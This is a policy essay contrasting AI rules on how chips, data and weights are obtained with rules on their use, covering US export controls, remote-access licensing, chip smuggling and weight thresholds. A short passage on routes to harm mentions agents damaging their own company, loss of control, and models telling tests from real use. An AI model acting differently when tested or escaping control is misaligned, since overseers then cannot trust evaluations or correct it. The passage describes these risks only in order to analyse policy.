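# Regulating AI by origin or by use: rules on how chips, data and models are obtained, and rules on what is done with them

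## Two kinds of rule and the risks they are meant to reduce

Some government rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply when a developer obtains what it needs to build a system, such as chips or books to train it on. Others apply when someone uses the finished system, for example to rank job applicants or to look for security flaws in a bank's software. Legislators wrote many of these rules to address older harms, such as theft, piracy and discrimination. Whether they also reduce frontier risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, depends partly on how companies build and release those systems.

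### From chips and data to weights and answers

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes computing power, data and skilled labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power, or compute, comes from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

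The data are mostly text, images and audio from across the internet. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model weights. Further training then prepares the raw model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Some developers also train on the answers of somebody else's model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which cheaply gives the student a good part of the teacher's ability.

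Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model and alter it by training it further. The model produces answers, and once a company connects it to a web browser or a code editor, it can also take actions. People in the field then call it an agent.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter those requests, keep logs, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Researchers can study the model, small firms can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to a third party. But users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model, nobody monitors what they do on their own machines, and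 the developer cannot recall the copies. The same review put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Stolen cars and dangerous driving

British law on cars contains both kinds of rule. Under the Theft Act 1968, in the sections headed *Offences relating to goods stolen etc* (2013), a person commits an offence if they dishonestly receive a car, or dishonestly help to keep, move or sell it for someone else, knowing or believing that it is stolen. The maximum sentence is fourteen years, and the offence does not depend on how well the person drives.

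The Road Traffic Act 1988, by contrast, regulates use. Under its *Part I Principal Road Safety Provisions*, a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Driving a car that is obviously dangerous in its current state also counts. The test does not depend on where the car came from, but it can depend on who is driving. The standard for a police driver with prescribed training, on police business, is that of a competent and careful constable with the same training.

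A provenance rule, then, is a rule whose trigger is how or from where someone obtained a chip, a dataset or a model. A use rule is a rule whose trigger is what someone uses the chip, dataset or model for, or who that someone is. (Some AI laws have a different trigger, such as training compute, test results or number of users, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts through the options.)

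Whether a model was lawfully made does not determine whether it is dangerous. A developer could buy every chip under licence, pay for every journal article, and still produce a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. That model would break no rule on origin. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, a concern that had nothing to do with whether the training data were lawful. Conversely, a small model trained on pirated detective novels and used to suggest titles for detective novels would have an unlawful origin but pose almost no danger. *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (Lemley 2017) gives a similar example, in which a researcher uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a new drug. The research may infringe the patent, but the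 drug does not, and patients are no worse off for how it was discovered.

How a model was obtained sometimes affects how dangerous it is. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can remove its safeguards and has none of the developer's reputational or commercial reasons to be careful. The theft itself creates the danger, because it changes who controls the model.

People who favour use rules often start from the view that danger lies in what someone does with a tool. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare careful, experienced drivers taking large pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats pose the greater risk, although the trucks are more powerful. Frazier and Reddie are criticising regulation by training compute, and they still want developers to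 disclose where training data came from. They want this disclosure as evidence of whether a model suits its intended job, rather than as a way to punish unlawful sourcing.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, argues that rules on developers can make up for gaps in rules on use, since a developer can change the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests and a customer can do neither. This is its response to the familiar argument that governments should regulate uses and leave the underlying technology alone. The response seems right, if incomplete. A speed limit works because the police can watch the road, but there is often no similar way to watch how somebody uses a model on their own computer.

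### Taint

By the time anyone discovers that a developer acquired books or chips unlawfully, the developer has often finished training and may have deleted the books or sold the chips. Rules about acquisition stay relevant because of taint, the legal effect by which an unlawful origin also makes it unlawful to later hold or use the thing or anything made from it.

The Theft Act contains a simple rule based on origin. If a thief sells a stolen car and buys a boat with the money, the boat also counts as stolen goods. The car stops counting as stolen when it returns to its owner or to other lawful custody. Training data are harder to give back because their influence is spread across the model's weights, and deleting the original files leaves the model as capable as before.

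Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sanctions for unlawfully copying data should apply to the model as well as the source files. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a developer could filter or "unlearn" the copied data so well that the model's answers matched those of a model that never saw it. They argue that the developer would still be liable because the unlawful copying had already happened. And if the only sanction were deleting the source files, a company that broke the rule would keep most of what it gained, which would almost invite companies to break it.

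Existing law is less uniform than that argument suggests. Taint extends furthest in trade secret law. According to Lemley, an American court held a company liable for using a rival's secrets to design a deliberately different product. Courts also issue "head-start" injunctions, which keep a firm out of the market for a year if theft let it enter a year early. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) treats making or selling infringing goods as an unlawful use of the secret if the maker or seller knew, or ought to have known, that the secret had been used unlawfully. It defines such goods broadly, as those whose design, functioning, production or marketing "significantly benefits" from the secret.

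Copyright law has a much shorter reach. Lemley found in 2017 that American copyright owners could not block a final product that did not itself infringe, or collect damages on it. Patent law fell in between, since courts would not block such a product but might allow a claim to royalties on it. According to MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI*, unlawful data collection does not automatically bar every later use of a model under European data protection law.

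Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that, for copyright purposes, a model's weights are themselves copies, because someone with the right tools could extract protected passages from them. Much therefore depends on whether a court sees a model as a copy of the books or as something its developer made using them. If the court sees it only as something made using them, then under Lemley's test the outcome would depend on the infringer's state of mind, the likelihood of detection and how much the final product contributes. The case for taint is stronger for a deliberate, well-hidden theft than for an honest mistake in a model that relies little on the disputed data.

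Rules on how data is obtained must also cover models derived from those trained on illegally obtained data. If one developer trains a model on pirated books, a second distils that model and a third distils the second, someone has to prove that the third model is connected to the books. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) points out that even with a published summary of training data, a plaintiff would find it nearly impossible to trace where a model's abilities came from.

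### Four routes to large-scale harm

The most familiar route to harm is misuse by outsiders, where a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights uses a model to attack computer networks or work on a weapon. These acts are already crimes, so a further law against them adds little. A use rule usually helps by requiring the company running the model to refuse or report such requests, but with open-weight models there may be no such company.

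A second route to harm is theft or spread of capability, which puts a powerful model in the hands of people its developer never chose. They may steal the weights, distil the model or download what the developer has published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but research it cites indicates that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Capability can also spread without wrongdoing. In the strategic model of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), returns to extra compute diminish, so the advantage of very large AI models over modest ones shrinks and actors with little money catch up. A provenance rule cannot address this kind of spread, because these actors have not taken anything.

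Harm might also begin inside the company that built the system, without anyone there intending it. Developers use models for their own work, and an agent with access to a company's code and machines could do damage before any customer sees it. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Testing gives limited assurance because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Obtaining chips and data lawfully does not prevent this kind of harm, and a use rule that applies only once a company sells or releases a product takes effect too late to prevent it.

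The last route is a race between companies or between states. Competition gives each developer a reason to cut back on safety work, and a government that slows its own companies may fear that a rival will overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that leaks from the frontier, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. In the model, some domestic safety rules lower the risk from the leader's own work but raise the global risk, because they let the follower catch up late, when systems are most capable. Slowing diffusion or the follower's own research makes catching up take longer. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates about real countries, but they suggest how rules on chips, weights and distillation could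 affect races even when they don't make any particular model safer.

### When a rule deters

Most rules work, when they work, by making a breach unattractive. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account: as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, has it, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company or a smuggler, a simple version is that the rule deters when

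$$pF + D > G$$

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. *D* is the cost of delay, which the rule-breaker bears even if undetected, because hidden routes are slower.

The practical case for taint is that it can deter violations without better detection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by training on data it has no right to. It has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $200 million, and covering its tracks causes delays that cost $10 million. The expected cost is $20 million in fines plus $10 million in delays, so breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of detection exceeds 15 percent. If a court would also order the developer to destroy the model, at a further loss of $300 million, the expected cost rises to $60 million and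 the break-even chance of detection falls to 6 percent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation in rupees for companies that hold personal data. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and lost reputation costs another billion. With those figures, a company complies if the chance that a breach occurs and is detected is above 2.9 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The figures are illustrative, but the conclusion probably applies more generally. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) finds that penalties can prevent nearly all distillation if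 detection is reliable.

The formula has limits. A fine cannot take more than the offender has. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights faces almost no chance of punishment, so the expected penalty, *pF*, is close to zero, and only delay or better security will hold it back. Deterrence also works through people's choices, so it can make a company more careful but cannot prevent an accident that the company did not foresee.

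### Five questions for any rule

How much a rule of either kind can reduce frontier risk depends largely on five things: what triggers it, who can detect a breach, what happens to the model afterwards, how a determined person could get around the rule, and which of the four routes to harm it covers.

The offence of handling a stolen car is a rule about origin. It applies to anyone who deals dishonestly with a car they know or believe to be stolen. The owner notices the loss and can describe the car to the police, who can check its number plate and return it. Thieves get around the law by using false papers or selling to an unsuspecting buyer. The offence makes theft less profitable but does not address dangerous uses of a car, such as speeding. AI models differ mainly in that copying is harder to detect and to undo. The owner of copied weights or data still has the original and may never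 notice, and returning one copy does not remove the others.

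## Advanced chips: from licensing shipments to licensing remote access

Chips are the easiest ingredient of a frontier model to control at the source because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used its export laws to keep the most powerful chips from Chinese companies. At first the rules covered only the movement of the chips. Since November 2026 they also cover customers who rent computing power, such as a company in Shenzhen using a data centre in Malaysia.

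### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to ship a chip abroad starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The exporter then looks up the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, a group of countries under US arms embargoes, and a 3A090 chip going there needs a licence. BIS may review an application case by case or presume that it will refuse.

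An end-use control is an export rule based on what the buyer or a later holder will do with an item. A chip that needs no licence for a hospital may need one for a weapons laboratory in the same city. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei, that cannot receive goods under US jurisdiction without a licence.

That jurisdiction extends to chips made outside the United States. The chipmaker TSMC produces most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, but American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to certain items made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant that relies on US equipment. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the United States claims authority over nearly every advanced chip, including those that Chinese companies design for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced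 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further versions of the rule that December.

End-use controls usually apply only to someone with "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Export lawyers take this to include awareness of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out gets no protection. An honest seller deceived by a good forgery has probably not broken an end-use control. But shipping a listed chip to China without a licence is a civil violation whatever the exporter believed.

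The ordinary requirement for a shipping licence works much like an origin rule, because a chip that reached China without a licence has an unlawful origin. End-use controls are use rules, and American policy on chips has moved back and forth between the two approaches.

### Thresholds from 2022 to 2026

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

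Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and the TPP is the same.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia slowed the link and sold China the A800 and the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the chips they replaced. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed and set a threshold of 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP), with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. No one broke the law at any point, because engineers can use a threshold on a product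 to design one that complies.

The 2023 rule also required a licence to sell the chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. A Beijing firm could therefore no longer avoid the licence requirement by buying chips through a Singapore subsidiary, though the subsidiary could still rent remote access to them.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule". That left some doubt about the older licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries until BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered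 Entities* (2026) describes the confirmation.

Meanwhile, Washington had loosened the controls on shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allowed case-by-case review of license applications for some chips that BIS would previously have presumed to refuse. The limit was a TPP of 21,000, high enough for Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own remote users. The government was therefore willing to let some powerful chips into China months before it restricted Chinese companies from renting similar ones elsewhere.

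### Huawei's Ascend chips and General Prohibition 10

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance is one of the clearest examples in AI regulation of treating a product as tainted by its origin.

General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, repairing, using or otherwise dealing in an item if they know that somebody has violated the regulations in connection with it. BIS applied this to the Ascend chips, reasoning that their makers very probably used American technology, software or machinery. The chips therefore fall under US law through the foreign direct product rule, and producing or transferring them required a licence, which BIS presumed nobody had obtained. Every later dealing with the chips is then a further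 violation, and CM Trade Law notes that this applies to people of any nationality anywhere in the world.

Some evidence supported the first step. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B found a component that TSMC had made. TSMC had reportedly supplied it to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei.

BIS extended the presumption to comparable chips from any company headquartered in a D:5 country. A user can try to rebut it, but CM Trade Law expected this to be hard in practice. In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, but it soon replaced that sentence with a milder warning about risk. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measure. The threat put companies with business in both countries in an awkward position.

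Ascend chips are easy to recognise, and Huawei openly advertises its large systems, but enforcement is harder. BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Guizhou or fine a company that wants nothing from the United States. A bank in Dubai or a cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur has more to lose from US penalties, so the guidance probably does more to discourage exports of Chinese chips than to stop their use in China.

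The rule forbids acts involving the chips themselves, so it also seems not to cover downloading a model that a Chinese company trained on them. It applies whatever the chips compute, so forecasting the weather on an Ascend chip breaks the rule as much as designing a weapon does.

### The policy statement on training

BIS took nearly the opposite approach in a second document issued the same day, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The statement applied even to chips with no history of export violations. A supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A provider that already had the chips might need a licence before using them for such training. The statement also covered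 Americans who supported the training, for instance under a service contract.

The rule was also much narrower than this suggests, because the licence requirement could arise only when there was knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. BIS had determined that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" such uses, but a seller can know that a use is possible without knowing that anyone intends it. A Chinese developer renting chips to train a chatbot could truthfully say that it had no military plans, and if it then published the weights, an army could download them.

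The statement was also about training and did not mention inference, the running of a finished model, which uses a large share of computing power.

BIS made up for some of this with other kinds of pressure. It warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for conduct against US interests, even if the company had broken no rule. It also published a list of red flags, such as a buyer with a residential address or a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China, and said that data centres of 10 megawatts or more deserved extra scrutiny. These warnings might have led cautious suppliers to turn Chinese customers away, but others could continue to serve them.

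### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS had taken this indirect approach because it had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same hardware would have required a licence.

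The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. Its text uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The rule attaches a licence requirement to the chips in the data centre, and renting remote access to them triggers that requirement. Some news reports described the rule less precisely as treating remote access as an export.

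The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, applies when a party exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data centre can be anywhere. The section does not require knowledge of a military purpose, a requirement that was the weak point of the 2025 statement. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

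"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, whether in a single data centre or across several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

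The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 5,000 chips to serve Malaysian banks, and a year later rents most of them to a company from Hangzhou. The operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Export law normally disregards small amounts of American content in foreign products, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on that exception here.

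Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat may matter more than a fine to a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

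### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, if one uses Nvidia's figure for ordinary "dense" calculations and not the doubled figure that it advertises for a special case. The limit therefore corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw a little over one megawatt, about a tenth of the 2025 threshold for extra scrutiny.

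California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Chips never reach their theoretical speed in training, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run project. At that rate the time needed is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{758 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about ten and a half years. This assumes 16-bit arithmetic and no interruptions. A developer that did all its calculations in 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency would need a little over five. Newer chips do not change the picture much, because the limit is on total performance: around 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips would use it up. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, or 39 times the limit.

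So nobody can stay under the limit and train a frontier model from scratch on a useful schedule, but smaller projects are possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. That would take 153 days on 758 H800s. The limit also leaves room to adapt an existing model or to run one for a moderate number of users.

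A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This works badly for pre-training, where the chips must constantly exchange results, but much better for answering users' requests or producing the many practice answers that developers now use in later training. Those activities have become more important, so a limit designed around one large cluster may become less restrictive over time.

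### Objections to the rule

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without advance notice or a chance to comment beforehand, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

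A more serious objection concerns chips rented to Chinese customers before November, when operators could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether such arrangements were lawful. If BIS is right, some operators of existing data centres have a compliance problem they did not know about. BIS's legal authority over remote access is also in question. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access expressly within the export control statute, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

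The limit is unclear in at least one respect, because BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s in the same building, it is hard to tell whether the operator is over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

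The rule may also have a gap inside the United States. In export law, an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so a chip that never leaves the United States has been neither exported nor transferred in-country. A Chinese company renting computing power in Virginia would therefore seem to fall outside the new section, though the 2025 statement might still apply to the Americans who help it.

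Cloud companies complain that the rule costs them money. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's findings. The lost sales are also a sign that the rule has had some effect on what Chinese customers can rent.

### Smuggling and rental

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked largely from press reports and known cases.

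Court cases give smaller but firmer numbers and show how smugglers work, though they cover only those who were caught. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, they set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

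The largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, instead describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the November rule, amid questions about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts sales to China at more than $7 billion.

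Moving the chips to China without a licence would already have been illegal, but renting them out from Malaysia or Indonesia may well have been lawful until November 2026. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they should be, which could be true even if every user was Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot AI is also alleged to have trained its Kimi K3 model on rented servers in Thailand.

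SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, far more than CNAS estimated. The estimates use different units, so the last column below converts them into numbers of chips. It assumes $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, and 1.5 to 2 kilowatts of power per chip.

| Evidence | Reported quantity | What it covers | Rough number of chips |
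|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Smuggling in 2024 | Median 140,000 |
| Houston case | At least $160 million | One scheme, 2024–25, including attempts | 4,000 |
| The Information | More than $7 billion | Sales linked to Alice Huang | 175,000 or more |
| SemiAnalysis, in AIAIAI.FYI | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 750,000 to 1 million |

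The rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count some chips. If the highest estimate is roughly right, enough chips have got past the shipping controls to matter for training frontier models, since a run on 29,000 H100s can reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days.

Incentives help explain why chips are smuggled. The maximum civil fine for most export violations is about twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler makes a 50 percent profit on a shipment, the fine alone is a deterrent only if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. The threat of prison and the loss of the chips also deter smugglers, but detection is weak. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

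The remote access rule makes data centre operators responsible for detection. They know far more about their customers than a customs officer does, but their knowledge is incomplete. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company or a reseller of computing power. It can also move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it left China for Singapore. BIS expects operators to look into indirect ownership and control, and how well this works will depend on how thoroughly they investigate reliable paying customers.

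### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could make smuggling easier to detect. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time *t* for the round trip sets an upper limit on the distance *d*:

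$$d \leq \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}$$

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. However, someone might extract the chip's key from the hardware, and some chips might stop answering. An inspector would then have to find out whether a chip that stopped answering is in China, in storage or broken.

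Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives followed with a House version. As introduced, the bill required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment, and it required exporters to report signs of diversion. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. In December 2025 Nvidia revealed optional software that data centre operators could install to check the location of their chips.

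Nvidia has opposed mandatory mechanisms for disabling chips remotely, arguing that attackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Location checks do not require such a mechanism, but buyers may not believe that a chip with location checks lacks one, and some might prefer a slower Chinese chip.

Even perfect location checks would not enforce the remote access rule, because a chip confirmed to be in Johor may still be used remotely by a company in Hangzhou. Detecting that requires someone to know who the customer is.

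### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Domestic supply was also limited. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The trade in smuggled and rented chips is further evidence, because few people would take those risks for something they could easily buy at home.

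Estimates of total capacity also show a wide gap. Pilz and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their largest systems. The gap has causes besides export controls, including how much American companies spend.

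Critics reply that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. Once those companies could not count on Nvidia, they became guaranteed customers for Huawei, and their engineers' work improved Huawei's products. In 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying even the chips that Washington allowed. Jensen Huang said that year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

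Restricting rental could add to this. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run the models abroad. When they rent from a foreign data centre, its operator can see how much computing power they use and can cut them off, but the United States would have neither option with a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares a future of strict enforcement with one in which Washington trades chip access for concessions from China. It considers a middle path more likely than either. That may be the worst way to run such a policy, because Chinese companies that expect restrictions to return have a reason to invest in domestic chips, and each relaxation supplies them with American chips in the meantime.

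The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured well by how much, and the benefit is likely to shrink as Chinese chips improve. In a race like the one Gan modelled, a delay could still reduce frontier risk by giving the leader time for safety work, but no export rule requires the leader to use the time that way.

The chip rules do little about misuse or accidents at American companies, which can get chips lawfully. They also do little once a model has been trained. BIS can fine the exporter, cut off the data centre or put the developer on the Entity List, but the developer keeps the finished weights and can copy them to any country within hours.

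## Model weights: export licences and theft

Model weights cross borders easily, so a government that controls chips may want to control weights too. The United States is the only country to have tried requiring export licences specifically for weights, and it never enforced the requirement. Theft of weights falls mostly under trade secret law, which legislators wrote for things like recipes and customer lists.

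### Classification 4E091

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability because more compute generally produces a more capable model and developers set a compute budget before training.

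The entry included a method of counting. In a simple network, each piece of training data takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to correct the weights, so the total is

$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of data. For a language model, *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. That comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

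A developer could try to keep its own total low by training on another model's answers, and BIS had a rule for this. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent on training it as well. Suppose a developer used 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a small model on the answers of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The small model would count as having taken more than 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and would need a licence. This was the part of 4E091 closest to a provenance rule, since a model's legal status could depend on where its training data came from.

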